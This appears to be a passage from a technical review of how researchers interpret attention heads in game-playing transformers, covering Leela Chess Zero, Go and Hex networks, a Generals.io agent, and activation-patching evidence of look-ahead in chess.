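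The Lc0 developers described similar heads in BT4, the fourth of Leela's transformers. Most of them follow the moves of rooks, bishops, knights, pawns or kings, and the attention weights tend to decrease with distance from the query square. The published examples come from two heads in layer 4, one in layer 5 and one in layer 13. The layer 13 head attends to the opponent's pieces that can move to the query square. Jenner and colleagues inspected another Leela network by eye and listed 78 of its 360 heads as following knights, bishops or rooks.

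These patterns are very unlikely to be coincidences, even with 30,720 maps per position. In a random map, the eight brightest squares would be exactly the eight squares a knight's move from e4 about once in 4.4 billion tries. BT4 learned the patterns from training alone. The network that Jenner and colleagues studied also got information about how pieces move from its input, which lists, for every square, the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move.

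### Why the maps hardly change between positions

Monroe and Chalmers also found that a head's map stays nearly the same from one position to the next. A head whose map follows how a certain piece moves keeps that pattern even after the piece has left the board.

The way their network calculates scores offers an explanation. For every pair of squares i and j, the network learns two vectors, here called bᵢⱼ and cᵢⱼ, and adds them to the query and key vectors:

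scoreᵢⱼ = (xᵢQ + bᵢⱼ) · (xⱼK + cᵢⱼ) / √d

Multiplying this out gives four terms, each divided by √d:

- (xᵢQ) · (xⱼK) depends on what the two tokens contain.
- (xᵢQ) · cᵢⱼ depends on the query square's token and on where the two squares are. It could favour diagonals when the query square holds a bishop.
- bᵢⱼ · (xⱼK) depends on the key square's token and on where the two squares are. It could favour an enemy knight that stands a knight's move away.
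- bᵢⱼ · cᵢⱼ depends only on where the two squares are. After training it is a fixed number, the same in every position.

If the fixed term is much larger than the others, the map will hardly change from one position to another. Suppose that in a knight head it adds 4 to the scores of the eight squares a knight's move from e4 and nothing to the other 56. With that term alone, each of the eight gets a weight of about 11%, or 89% together, in every position. If the other terms add 1 for an enemy knight on f6, the weight of f6 more than doubles to 25% and the other seven squares fall to about 9% each, so the eight together get 90%. The map still shows the same eight bright squares, although f6 is now brighter than the rest.

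To see how the head responds to a position, a researcher should therefore subtract the head's average map over many positions from its map for that position. Otherwise, the map mostly shows the fixed pattern.

The network benefits from these pair vectors. Monroe and Chalmers compared three ways of telling a 6-million-parameter network where the squares are. It predicted Leela's preferred move 57.44% of the time when each token had only its own position added, and 58.23% when each attention score had a bias based on the distance and direction between the squares. It reached 59.27% with the pair vectors, which also change the information that squares send. At this size, doubling the network adds only about 1.5 points. The comparison doesn't show what any single head contributes.

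### How smolgen brings in the rest of the board

Leela's developers first used a term similar to the fixed term, giving each head one learned number for every pair of squares and adding it to that pair's attention score. This made the network play as well as one 50% larger. They then wanted these numbers to vary with the position on the board.

Their solution, smolgen, works in four steps. These are the sizes that the Lc0 developers give, though they vary between networks:

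1. It reduces each of the 64 tokens to 32 numbers and joins them into one list of 2,048.
2. It compresses that list into 256 numbers, which summarize the whole board.
3. For each head, it turns the summary into another 256 numbers.
4. It uses these to produce 4,096 extra scores for the head, one for each pair of squares.

The last step uses the same parameter table for every head. Monroe and colleagues describe this step as mixing templates. Each template is a fixed set of 4,096 scores, and each head combines the templates in proportions that depend on the position. Smolgen made the network play as if it were 50% larger and slowed it by only 10%.

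Smolgen also makes it harder to trace how an attention map arises. With pair vectors, the score between g5 and f7 depends only on the tokens of those two squares and on fixed parameters. With smolgen, a pawn on a2 can change that score without changing either token. The pawn's effect passes through a compressed summary that mixes all 64 squares, and no simple formula separates it from the effects of other pieces. Jenner and colleagues expected smolgen to make attention patterns much harder to explain, and they used the final weights without trying to explain how those weights arose.

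Smolgen complicates tests that change the board. If a head gives less weight to an attacking piece after another piece moves, the head may have responded because the threat ended, or smolgen may have responded to the board as a whole. A researcher could separate these explanations by running the network on the changed board while keeping smolgen's scores from the original board.

### What the 2026 Chessformer paper adds

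The network with pair vectors and the design that Monroe and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026 are both called Chessformer. The 2026 design uses smolgen instead of pair vectors. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the strongest network of this design matches BT4. BT4 is public, so anyone can draw its attention maps.

Monroe and colleagues draw separate maps for the two parts of the score, the dot product and smolgen's bias. Because the network adds these parts before the softmax, their effects on the weight multiply:

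αᵢⱼ ∝ exp(dot productᵢⱼ) × exp(biasᵢⱼ)

In one example, the query square is c1, where White has a rook. The dot product gives more weight to important pieces anywhere on the board, and the bias gives more weight to squares a rook's move away. Together they focus attention on a pinned black knight on c5, which can't move without exposing a more valuable piece behind it.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose the dot product adds 3 for each of six important pieces, the bias adds 3 for each of the 14 squares a rook's move from c1, and only c5 gets both. Then c5 receives about 50% of the weight, and each square that gets only one of them receives about 2.5%.

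Monroe and colleagues also measured how much each part varies in Maia-3, a Chessformer trained to predict human moves, using 30,000 positions from human games. They correlated the 64 scores for one query square in one head with another such set.

| Average correlation | Bias | Dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Same query square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Same position, different query squares | 0.005 | 0.816 |

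The bias therefore mostly encodes which squares are linked, and it changes only moderately with the position. The dot product mostly encodes which squares matter in the current position, and it varies little between query squares. This supports the earlier observation that maps hardly change, but only for one part of the score.

A threat is a relation between particular pieces in a particular position. On average, the bias captures little about the position, and the dot product captures little about which piece is related to which. A map could still show a threat by combining the two, as the pinned knight suggests. But the rook's map might also single out an important knight on c5 that isn't pinned. To find out, a researcher would have to remove the pin without moving the knight and see whether the knight's weight falls.

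A few heads may also respond to attacks without this showing up in the averages. A correlation doesn't depend on how large the scores are, so we can't tell from the table which part influences the final weights more.

Labels such as "knight head" can mislead, because the moves a head covers can change during a game. In the new paper's strongest network, the bias of head 11 in layer 14 covers many kinds of movement early in the game and mainly king moves later, so someone who looked only at endgames might call it a king head. Monroe and colleagues found that the bias responds mainly to broad changes like the shift from early to late game, and less to where individual pieces are.

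Their clearest signs of threats come from feed-forward networks, not attention. They trained a transcoder on two middle layers of Maia-3. A transcoder is a simpler model that reproduces the output of feed-forward networks using units that are mostly inactive at any one time. This one has 8,192 units, called features. They examined individual features by looking at the squares that activated each one most. One feature responds to an enemy king in danger of checkmate on its back rank, and another to an enemy pawn that attacks or threatens to attack a knight or bishop. They described 38 features, taking them in order instead of choosing the best, and could not interpret six. The descriptions are based on examples, so they show that the features are plausible, but not that Maia-3 uses them to choose moves.

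In the abstract on the conference's website, Monroe and colleagues write that other chess transformers divide positions into tokens in ways that are "not amenable to interpretability techniques". This is fair for attention maps drawn on a board. Maia-2's tokens are channels of a convolutional network, and those of another model, Allie, are moves, so their attention weights don't connect squares. The claim is too strong for other techniques, since Jiao and colleagues used probes to read threats from Maia-2 with high accuracy.

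### From possible moves to threats

An attention map that only follows knight moves can appear to show a threat. Suppose Black has a knight on b4, and White has a king on e1 and a rook on a1. Black threatens to play the knight to c2, forking the king and rook. A knight head's map for c2 highlights a1, a3, b4, d4, e1 and e3, which include the squares of the attacker and both targets. But if the head's fixed term dominates, the map highlights the same six squares at the start of the game, when no black knight is near c2.

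One way to test whether a head detects the fork or only follows knight moves is to leave the knight, king and rook where they are and move White's queen from f3 to d1, where it guards c2. If nothing else guarded c2 before, the fork worked, but now White can take the knight when it lands there. Only a head that detects the fork should respond to this change. This is a better test than moving the knight from b4 to b5, which also removes the fork but makes the knight darker on the map only because b5 isn't a knight's move from c2.

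The heads that mark pieces able to reach the query square come closer to a map of attackers and defenders. A marked black piece is attacking the piece on the query square if that piece is White's, and defending it if it is Black's. However, these heads can also mark pieces that can't reach the square. In one position, with f6 as the query square, one such head (head 4 in layer 10 of BT4) marks a black knight on d4, which can't move to f6.

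The Lc0 developers think this head uses a shortcut. The token for f6 already records that a black knight and a black bishop can reach the square. The head gives weight to every black knight or bishop that is a knight's, bishop's or rook's move away. The knight on d4 is on the same diagonal as f6, so the head gives it weight too, although knights can't move diagonally. The mistake may not affect Leela's choice of move, because other heads may have the correct information.

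Even a correct map of attackers doesn't show which attacks matter. Suppose a black queen attacks a white knight on f6. If a white pawn defends the knight, Black would usually lose the queen by taking it. Without the pawn, White may lose the knight and get nothing in return. A map of the black pieces that can reach f6 could look the same in both cases, because the positions differ by a white pawn.

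In about half of the heads in layer 12, a late layer of BT4, squares across the board give much of their attention to b2, b4 and a3, a pattern that shows neither moves nor attackers. The developers suggest that these squares might store information about the whole board and pass it on. They might also be attention sinks. In either case, a bright b4 on one of these maps would give little information about the piece there.

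### What the maps are useful for

Piece-movement heads appear in Leela networks with 109, 191 and 243 million parameters and with different ways of representing position, so they aren't specific to one training run. They also give researchers specific ideas to test. Jenner and colleagues, for instance, used them to choose which attention weights to cut.

The developers' explanation of the mistake on f6 can also be tested. If another black knight can really reach f6, moving that knight away should also darken the knight on d4, which hasn't moved. If the d4 knight stays bright, the explanation is probably wrong.

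Attention maps have already helped developers improve Leela, a use that doesn't require the maps to explain any particular move. Maps of the first attention layer suggested that the layer did very little, so the developers changed the input to give every square information about the whole board from the start. With this change, the network played as if it were 15% larger but took 5% longer to run.

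Several free tools draw these maps. Monroe and Chalmers credit the GitHub user jkormu with the viewer they used. An example in lczerolens' *Visualise Heatmaps* loads the network that Jenner and colleagues studied and draws one head's map for a knight on f3. It uses the weights after the softmax, so the map doesn't separate smolgen's contribution from the rest. The example also draws saliency maps of the same position, but for a different, convolutional network, so they aren't a suitable check on the attention map.

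In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) released chessformer_lens, an app for Maia-3 that can show the bias and the dot product separately. Users can also switch off a head and see how the move scores change, as Litman explains in the announcement.

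## Maps read as game concepts in Go, Hex and Generals.io

Stones in Go and Hex don't move once placed, so attention maps can't show how pieces move. Researchers have instead read maps from these games as showing concepts, such as which stones are alive or which cells connect two groups. These concepts are closer to threats than a knight's moves are, because whether a group is alive depends on what the opponent can do to it.

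Ju and colleagues published five maps of this kind. They also measured how much attention helped their network with two long-range dangers in Go and found a clear improvement, but this doesn't test the maps. In Generals.io, researchers found an attention head that seems to track the enemy's hidden general, and they counted how often it was right.

### What attention added in Go and Hex

Ju and colleagues' network, ResTNet, alternates AlphaZero's convolutional residual blocks with attention blocks. Each token represents a single board point, and after each attention block the network puts the tokens back in their board positions so that the next convolution can process them.

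For 19×19 boards, Ju and colleagues kept the pattern that had worked best on 9×9, two residual blocks followed by one attention block. Their network starts with one residual block and then repeats the pattern three times. They compared it with a network of ten residual blocks.

Like AlphaZero, the Hex networks learned by self-play, with 500,000 games each. Self-play on the 19×19 Go board would have taken too much computation, so the Go networks, though similar in design to AlphaZero's, learned to imitate people from a million games between players ranked 7 to 9 dan on an online server.

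| | Residual blocks only | With attention blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against KataGo (19×19 Go) | 53.6% | 60.9% |
| Wins against MoHex (19×19 Hex) | 50.4% | 58.0% |
| Losses to an attack with surrounded groups (Go) | 70.44% | 23.91% |
| Ladder outcomes predicted correctly (Go) | 59.15% | 80.01% |

The KataGo opponents were four small versions of the program, and MoHex is a former computer Hex champion. The margins of error for the two Hex results overlap slightly, so the gain in Hex is less certain than the one in Go.

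### Surrounded groups and ladders

The attack in the table comes from a program that other researchers trained to beat KataGo. It gets KataGo to build a ring-shaped group around some of its stones, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo tends to evaluate the ring as safe until it can no longer prevent the capture. The attacking program beat KataGo in more than 90% of games, even though it plays ordinary Go worse than human amateurs.

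Ju and colleagues had each network play 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained such a ring. The network with attention lost less often from every position, though its losses ranged from 0 to 15 of the 30 games, depending on the position. Greater playing strength probably doesn't explain the improvement, since the attack also works on superhuman versions of KataGo.

*ResTNet* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, states that both networks used tree search in these games. The lower loss rate therefore measures the network and the search together. The policy network may have given better defences higher probabilities, or the value network's estimates may have reflected the danger sooner and steered the search away from it.

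The researchers also tested directly whether the networks could predict that the ring was lost. They added an output that predicts who will own each point at the end of the game, from −1 for White to +1 for Black, and measured its mean squared error. A confident wrong answer gives an error of 4, and an output of 0, which favours neither player, gives an error of 1. The average error fell from 2.58 without attention to 1.07 with it.

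So on average, the network with attention did slightly worse than one that always outputs 0, but its error varied widely between games. It was more accurate than the residual network in 20 of the 24 games, and its error was below 1 in 13, compared with four for the residual network. Attention helped with most of these rings, but the network still misjudged many of them.

The attacking program had learned to beat KataGo, and Ju and colleagues didn't retrain it against their own network. Retraining could matter a lot. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report in *Adversarial policies in Go* that a retrained version won most of its games against a Go agent built entirely on attention. Wu and colleagues also caution that their network may be vulnerable to attacks that don't depend on seeing the whole board.

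For ladders, Ju and colleagues used a probe. They froze each network and trained an extra output on about 1.66 million ladders from human games to predict whether the chased stones would escape, then tested it on another 166,500. Outputs above 0.5 counted as predicting escape, outputs below −0.5 as predicting capture, and anything in between as wrong.

This rule makes the size of the gap harder to interpret. In one ladder where the stones don't escape, the network with attention gave −0.961 and the residual network gave 0.442. The residual network's answer has the wrong sign, but −0.442 would also have counted as wrong. Some of its errors may therefore be correct answers with too little confidence.

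The ladder test also measures what the networks represent, not which moves they play. Ju and colleagues don't report whether the policy network with attention chooses better moves in ladders. Du's experiments with Leela Zero showed that attention isn't necessary for better ladder play.

### The five published maps

The Go maps come from two games, one with a surrounded group and one with a ladder. The table gives each map's source and Ju and colleagues' description of its bright areas.

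| Concept | Game | Player to move | Attention block | Head | Bright areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living stones | Go | Black | 1 | 4 | Only white stones that survive to the end of the game |
| Unsettled territory | Go | Black | 2 | 4 | The open centre, but not three areas that one player has surrounded |
| Escape route | Go | Black | 2 | 3 | Three black stones in danger, and a distant black stone they can connect to |
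| Winning chain | Hex | White | 2 | 3 | The black stones that Black needs to win, but not other black stones |
| Virtual connections | Hex | Black | 3 | 3 | Links that lead to a win for Black and that White can't break |

Each map has one query point, marked in green. On the escape-route map, it is the point where Black would play first to save the three stones. The researchers don't explain how they chose the other four query points.

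Two of the maps come close to showing a threat. In the escape-route position, White threatens to capture three stones, and the query point is the move that saves them. But the bright stones are the ones in danger and the one that helps them, not the white stones that threaten them. In the Hex position, the winning chain consists of Black's stones and it is White's turn, although White has no answer to the threat if Black can complete the chain whatever White does. Ju and colleagues don't say which move the policy network preferred in any of the five positions, so we can't compare the maps with its choices.

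### Simpler explanations for the same pictures

Ju and colleagues point out that the living white stones are spread over the whole board, which would make them very hard for a convolutional network to recognise. However, a network can judge most groups without seeing the whole board. The convolutions before the first attention block already cover at least 13×13 points around each token, so they could identify the safe groups, leaving the attention head only to gather the results.

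The head may also follow a simpler rule, such as attending to white stones with many empty points around them. If 50 of White's 60 stones survive, for example, a head that attended to white stones at random would still land on living ones 83% of the time. Testing this reading therefore depends on the white stones that later died, and the paper doesn't report how many there were.

The map of unsettled territory can also be explained in other ways. Its bright area is the centre of the board, so the head might attend to central points, or to empty points far from any stone. A position with a settled centre and an open corner would separate these possibilities. Researchers could also check, across thousands of positions, whether the head's weights are highest where the model's predicted ownership is close to 0, as they should be if the head follows unsettled territory.

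A researcher could test for the escape route by removing the distant black stone. If no other stone helps, the escape now fails, although the three stones in danger haven't moved. A head that detects escape routes should then give those three stones a different weight, while one that simply attends to black stones near the query point should give them the same weight as before.

Some of these matches may also be coincidences, because each concept has its own head and the researchers had a great many maps to choose from. At 4,332 per position, a game of 200 moves offers

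200 × 4,332 = 866,400

maps, and the rescaled colours give every one of them a bright red point.

The earlier version of the study also has maps of a winning chain and of virtual connections in Hex, but they come from a different network with six blocks. This could mean that separately trained networks learn the same concepts, or that anyone who looks through thousands of maps can find one that fits a familiar concept. We can't tell which, because the researchers didn't state a rule for choosing the head.

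On Ju and colleagues' project page, the Hex map of virtual connections has the same caption as one of the Go maps, "Uncertain territory". This is probably a copying error, since Hex players don't surround territory. Still, it shows how much readers depend on the caption to interpret a coloured board.

### Better defence doesn't validate the maps

In 2024, Wu and colleagues described the maps as a potential explanation of the network's decisions. In the version published in 2025, they make the stronger claim that the maps demonstrate that the network captures critical game concepts. They also give the number of the attention head that produced each map, but they add no new test of what the maps mean.

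The maps don't show which part of the network produced the measured gains. The network became much better at handling surrounded groups after attention blocks replaced three residual blocks, and one of its heads appears to mark living stones. But the replacement affected everything the network learned, so the improvement might come from that head, from some of the other 11, or from convolutions that use information from several heads.

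To settle this, a researcher could switch off head 4 of the first attention block in the trained network and replay the 24 positions against the attacking program. If that head protects the network, the network's losses should rise well above 23.91%, and switching off another head should raise them less. With 30 games per position, this takes 720 games for each head, or 8,640 for all 12. Ju and colleagues have released the trained networks, the positions and a command that displays the map for any block, head and point, so other researchers could run this experiment.

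### A head that follows the hidden general

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that learned only from the results of games against itself. The agent finished first in all ten weekly rankings during a two-month trial on the game's public ladder. It doesn't use tree search, so the attention map and the move come from the same pass through the network.

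The network has seven layers of eight attention heads, 56 in all. It divides a 24×24 grid into 64 patches of 3×3 cells, with one token for each patch. An extra token, called the value token, doesn't correspond to any part of the board, and the value network computes its estimate from this token.

In *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (Straka, 2026), the researchers found the head by displaying the maps of all 56 heads side by side, with the value token as the query, and stepping through games one move at a time. It stood out immediately because it seemed to follow the enemy's general. Three or four others looked meaningful but were harder to interpret.

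Most heads had no clear meaning, and many appeared to change function during a game, for instance when the two players first met or when someone captured a castle. One head tracked castles until the agent found the enemy general, then attended to something else, so a label based on a few early positions would have been wrong for the rest of the game. The labels for the heads in Ju and colleagues' network could also be wrong at other points in a game, since each is based on a single position.

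The head that follows the general is head 4 of layer 6. The researchers illustrate it with four moments from one game:

- On turn 1, its attention forms a curved band some distance from the agent's own general. The game places the two generals at least 17 steps apart, and the band covers the places this rule allows.
- By turn 44, the agent has met enemy units, and the map shows three likely locations.
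- By turn 55, only one location remains, although the agent has seen no more of the enemy.
- By turn 233, the agent has found the general, and the attention is on the correct patch.

The first version of the paper supported its interpretation with this game and a statement that the same pattern appeared in many others. The current version also reports, across 2,048 games, the share of turns at each stage of the game on which the head's highest weight fell on the patch with the enemy general.

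| Stage of the game | Correct patch |
|---|---|
| Before contact with the enemy | 3% |
| After contact, with the general still hidden | 32% |
| After the agent has seen the general | 94% |
| Random choice among 64 patches | 1.6% |

### What the count shows

The highest figure, 94%, is the least informative. Once the agent has seen a general, the network's input marks that location for the rest of the game, so the head can reach 94% by attending to the mark, without inferring anything.

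The 3% before contact is about twice the rate for a random choice, but the rules alone could explain the difference. Maps are 17 to 23 cells wide, so some of the 64 patches lie partly or wholly off the board. A 21×21 map fills only 49 patches. If the distance rule excludes half of them, a random guess among the rest would be correct about 4% of the time. A low figure at this stage isn't evidence against the head, since the agent has almost no other information to use.

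The 32% after contact, 20 times the random rate, is the strongest evidence. If the maps were random, even the best of 56 heads couldn't reach that rate over so many games. But a simpler rule might produce part of the result. Enemy units often come from the direction of their general, so a head that attended to the area behind the first enemy units would also do much better than chance. A guess based on that rule would be a stricter baseline than a random patch.

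Counting also shows that after contact, the head's highest weight is on the wrong patch about two turns out of three. Watching games gives a more favorable impression. Straka calls the head "strikingly accurate" and writes that it often finds the hidden general within a handful of moves. Its performance may still be good, since even a perfect observer would pick the right location only a third of the time if the evidence left three equally likely ones.

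The researchers say the map closely resembles the agent's belief about where the general is, expressed as probabilities. They could test this by checking whether patches with 20% of the board's attention contain the general about 20% of the time. Counting only the highest weight can't show whether the weights match probabilities in this way.

Their explanation of turn 55 also needs a test. They suggest that the agent ruled out the two nearer locations because an enemy there would already have attacked. But since turn 44 the network had also received new turn numbers and updated totals for the opponent's land and army, which the game displays throughout. A researcher could find out which of these mattered by keeping the board from turn 55, restoring the earlier turn number or totals, and checking whether the other two locations become bright again.

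### Whether the head influences the agent's moves

The network's design is a reason to take the researchers' warning about the head's causal role seriously. This map shows what the value token gathers, but the policy network takes only the board tokens as input. Information about the general can reach the policy from the value token only if a board token gathers it in a later layer.

The network has seven layers. If they are numbered from zero, as is common in programming, layer 6 is the last one and this map can't affect the move. If they are numbered from one, board tokens can gather information from the value token in layer 7.

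The map would still show what the value network uses to estimate who is winning. But without tree search, the agent doesn't use that estimate to choose moves during a game. Training used the estimate to identify moves that turned out better than expected. The head may therefore have helped train the policy without affecting any move the finished agent makes. Information about the general's location could still reach the policy, because other heads may bring similar information to the board tokens.

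The enemy general is also mainly a target, since the agent wins by capturing it. Its location may help the agent predict where an attack will come from, but the threat is an enemy army that can reach the agent's own general.

### How well the evidence supports each reading

The Generals.io claim could be tested because the simulator records where the enemy general is. The researchers could score the head against that position instead of judging whether a map looked right, and it could have scored no better than chance after contact. For Go and Hex, the same people chose the maps and interpreted them, and no result could have counted against their interpretations.

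Ju and colleagues could do the same kind of count on their maps. Game records show which stones survived, and programs can identify many virtual connections in Hex. For ladders, they already have 166,500 test positions with known outcomes. They could choose head 3 of the second attention block in advance, use the first move of the escape as the query point, and measure whether the weight on the chased stones depends on whether those stones can escape.

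The Generals.io study needs an experiment that changes the attention head. A researcher could cut the value token's attention to the patch with the highest weight and record how the value estimate and the probability of each move change. They could then cut the same amount of attention to other patches for comparison. If only the value estimate changes, the map shows something the agent uses to judge its chances, but not to choose its moves.

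To study threats, the researchers could look for a head whose attention follows hidden enemy armies as they approach the agent's general. The simulator also records where those armies are, so the researchers could measure how often the head's attention falls on them. They could then remove that attention and see whether the agent still moves its own army back to defend.

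## Cutting attention links in Leela Chess Zero

Jenner and colleagues ran several experiments on Leela Chess Zero that changed attention and recorded what happened to the move, which the studies of Go, Hex and Generals.io did not do. They used one attention head's maps to guess which squares the head connects, then set individual attention weights to zero and measured how much the policy network's preference for a move changed.

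The experiment tested whether Leela's network uses look-ahead, meaning information about moves it will make later, or only recognises what good moves tend to look like. Suppose White can give up a knight and then mate with a rook. The knight move is good only because of the mate, so a network that uses look-ahead needs information about the rook's square when it scores the knight move. Only attention can carry that information between squares.

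### The network and the puzzles

The researchers studied the policy network without search. It has 109 million parameters, and a slightly smaller Leela network playing without search has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Leela normally receives the last eight board positions as input. The researchers planned to alter positions and couldn't easily invent matching histories, so they retrained the network to use only the current position, and it played as well as before.

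They started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move. To find the ones most likely to require look-ahead, they compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a convolutional network with only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle had to meet three conditions:

- The weak network gave none of the player's moves in the solution a probability above 10%.
- Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%.
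- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so there was one obvious reply and therefore one future move to look for.

About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. In a post about the project, Jenner and colleagues explain that the results were noisy and the effects often small until they removed the puzzles the weak network could solve.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, checking the king on h8. Black has to take the knight with the pawn from h7, which opens the h-file, and White mates by moving a rook from d4 to h4. The researchers count White's and Black's moves in a single sequence, so the rook's move is the third. A move's target square is the one where the piece lands, so the first target is g6 and the third is h4.

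### Patching one square at a time

Activation patching, which Du used to study ladders in Go, needs both the original position and an altered copy in which the winning move no longer works. The researchers ran Leela on the altered copy and saved its tokens. They then ran it on the original, replaced a single square's token in one layer with the saved one, and let the network finish. If the winning move became much less likely, the original token must have held information that the network needed and that differed between the two positions.

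The altered copy has to be chosen carefully, because patching in values from unrelated puzzles made many parts of the network seem to matter, which was uninformative. So the researchers wrote a program that makes a few hundred small changes to each position, such as adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece. It keeps the changes that push Leela's probability for the winning move below 10% but hardly affect the weak network's assessment of that move. Among these, it picks the one that changes the weak network's move probabilities least. Patching then highlights what Leela detects and the weak network does not.

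In the knight puzzle, the altered copy differs from the original on h6. That square lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the rook's check. Patching h6 had the largest effect in an early layer because the two versions start out with no other difference. In the middle layers h4 became important, although its input is the same in both versions. In the late layers the important square was g6, which the policy network uses directly to score the knight move. The information seems to travel from h6 to h4 and then to g6.

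The average over all the puzzles follows the same course. The researchers measured each effect as a fall in the log odds of the winning move:

log odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

In layer 10, patching the third target lowered the move's log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. When the first target, the third target and the altered square were excluded, the largest effect from any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. Results were similar for the value network's estimate of White's or Black's winning chances.

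A later explainer with nearly the same title as the study, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), points out that this kind of patching tests whether a component is necessary. To test whether it is sufficient, one would do the reverse, putting the original token into the altered position and checking whether the winning move recovers. Jenner and colleagues tested necessity, so we don't know whether the token on h4 alone would restore the knight move.

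### One head and one link

To find out how the information gets from the third target to the first, the researchers patched the output of one attention head at a time. Head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger average effect than the other 359.

They then looked at its maps, where the third target often had a large weight when the query square was the first target. In 29.8% of puzzles, this weight was the largest of all 4,096 in the head, compared with about 0.02% if the largest weight fell on a random pair of squares. So the pattern isn't a coincidence, and it suggested that L12H12 brings information about the future move back to the square where it is needed now. But the maps couldn't show that this information affected the move, or whether it made the move more or less likely.

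The researchers tested the idea by setting only that weight to zero. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, and a drop of 1.5 would lower a move's probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

The attention weights for each of the 64 query squares add up to 1, so the head's weights total 64, and the link from the third target to the first accounts for at most 1 of that. The comparison therefore removed at least 63 times as much attention as cutting that link did, including every other link into the first target in this head. General damage to the head can't explain why cutting the single link had a larger effect.

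Even so, a bright link wasn't a reliable sign of a large effect. The link was the brightest in 29.8% of puzzles, but cutting it had a large effect in only a little over 10%. Even if all the large effects came from puzzles where the link was brightest, cutting it probably had a smaller effect in most of those puzzles.

In *38.3*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Filan (2024) asked Jenner how readers should judge the size of these effects. Jenner replied that they are often large where they occur, but that some puzzles show almost none. The researchers examined some of those puzzles by hand and could usually explain the lack of effect, though Jenner conceded that this might not convince readers.

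One possible reason is that the network has a second way to win. Jenner described an unpublished test on a few puzzles where either of two first moves leads to mate. When the researchers interfered with one of the moves, the network still evaluated the position as winning. When they interfered with both, its estimate fell by more than the two separate effects combined. An experiment that cuts one link at a time would miss both moves, because each makes up for the loss of the other.

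The main result also depends on the type of puzzle. In 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of all the original puzzles, the first two moves land on the same square, usually because the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. In the other 17% of the selected puzzles, cutting the single link had less effect than cutting the other 4,095 weights. The main result therefore holds for the whole set only because most of its puzzles are of the same-square type. The researchers suggest that L12H12 may do something else in the remaining ones.

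Since g6 is the target of both the knight's move and the pawn's capture, the link could also concern the capture. To check this, the researchers used puzzles in which the move and the capture have different targets, and cut the link from the third target to the second. This had even less effect than cutting the link to the first target, so the head probably serves the player's own move.

### Cutting links in piece-movement heads

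L12H12 brings information from the future move's square back to the present move's square. The researchers suspected that the network uses its piece-movement heads to work out what the future move would achieve. In attention maps of random positions, they had counted 22 heads that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, out of 360. These heads are spread fairly evenly over the 15 layers.

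For each puzzle, the researchers took the heads that follow the type of piece making the third move. In those heads, they set to zero every weight through which another square gathers information from the third move's target square, except the weight for the square the piece comes from. In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting every link out of h4 in all 29 rook heads, except the link to d4. The network could still represent the rook's move from d4 to h4, but the rook heads could no longer carry information from h4 to the squares a rook there would attack.

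The test used only puzzles with solutions longer than three moves, so that the third move still had consequences to work out. This excludes the knight puzzle, which ends in mate on the third move. In 60% of the puzzles tested, the log odds of the winning move fell by at least 1.5. For comparison, the researchers cut the links out of the third target in the heads for other piece types, and separately cut the links out of a random square. Neither had much effect. For a rook move, the other piece types have 49 heads in total, so the first comparison affects more heads than the main test does.

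The result is surprising because the maps of these heads show so little. A rook head's map is nearly the same in every position, so nobody could find the mate by looking at it. But the value vectors, which the map leaves out, change with the position. A head can therefore be necessary for choosing the network's move even if its map looks uninformative.

This test is less precise than the one on L12H12. It changes 1,827 weights, one for each of 63 query squares in each of 29 rook heads, and can't show which of them mattered. It also doesn't show what information the heads carry. The researchers expect the same heads to have many simpler uses, such as recording which squares a rook currently attacks.

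### Reading the third move with a probe

Cutting a link shows that the network uses the information passing through it, but not what the information is. To find out whether the tokens identify the third move, the researchers trained a probe modelled on the way L12H12 calculates its attention scores. For each square y, it computes

score(y) = (U x_y) · (V x_t)

where x_y is the token of square y, x_t is the token of the first target, and U and V are matrices fitted to 70% of the puzzles. A softmax turns the scores into a probability for each square. On the remaining 30% of puzzles, the probe picked the correct third target 92% of the time using the tokens after layer 12. Trained on an untrained copy of Leela, the same kind of probe reached 15%. A random guess would be right 1.6% of the time, but the untrained copy's tokens still contain the position of the pieces, which helps the probe.

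The probe doesn't use smolgen, the module that adds attention scores based on the whole board, so the tokens of the two squares are enough to identify the third move's target square. The high accuracy partly reflects the choice of puzzles, since each has one best line and Leela finds all of it. In ordinary positions there may be no single future move to predict.

In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that the probe alone would have been suggestive but hard to interpret. The researchers tried subtracting the direction that the probe reads from the tokens. This often made the network play worse, but so did other arbitrary changes to the same values. They also had no result in which adding a direction from the probe changed the network's move. The probe shows that the third target can be read from the tokens, and the cuts show that information from that square affects the first move. No experiment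 shows that the network uses exactly what the probe reads.

### Look-ahead or a learned pattern

A commenter on the post by Jenner and colleagues argued that a network without look-ahead would give the same results. In training, Leela could have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, White covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then have learned the exceptions one by one, such as when a black bishop on d2 can retreat to h6 to block the check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that had memorised this pattern would also need information about h4, so interfering with that square would make the knight move less likely.

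Jenner replied that the difference is one of degree. A rule might apply only to these exact squares, to the same arrangement anywhere on the board, or to any rook mate, and at some point it becomes general enough to call look-ahead. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads matter in a wide range of positions. The commenter disagreed, arguing that a true look-ahead procedure would handle combinations of pieces that never appeared in training, where a pattern would fail.

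The evidence doesn't settle this dispute, because the researchers didn't control what Leela had seen in training. They showed only that the network represents moves along one line of play. They reserve the word "search" for comparing several lines, which they didn't test.

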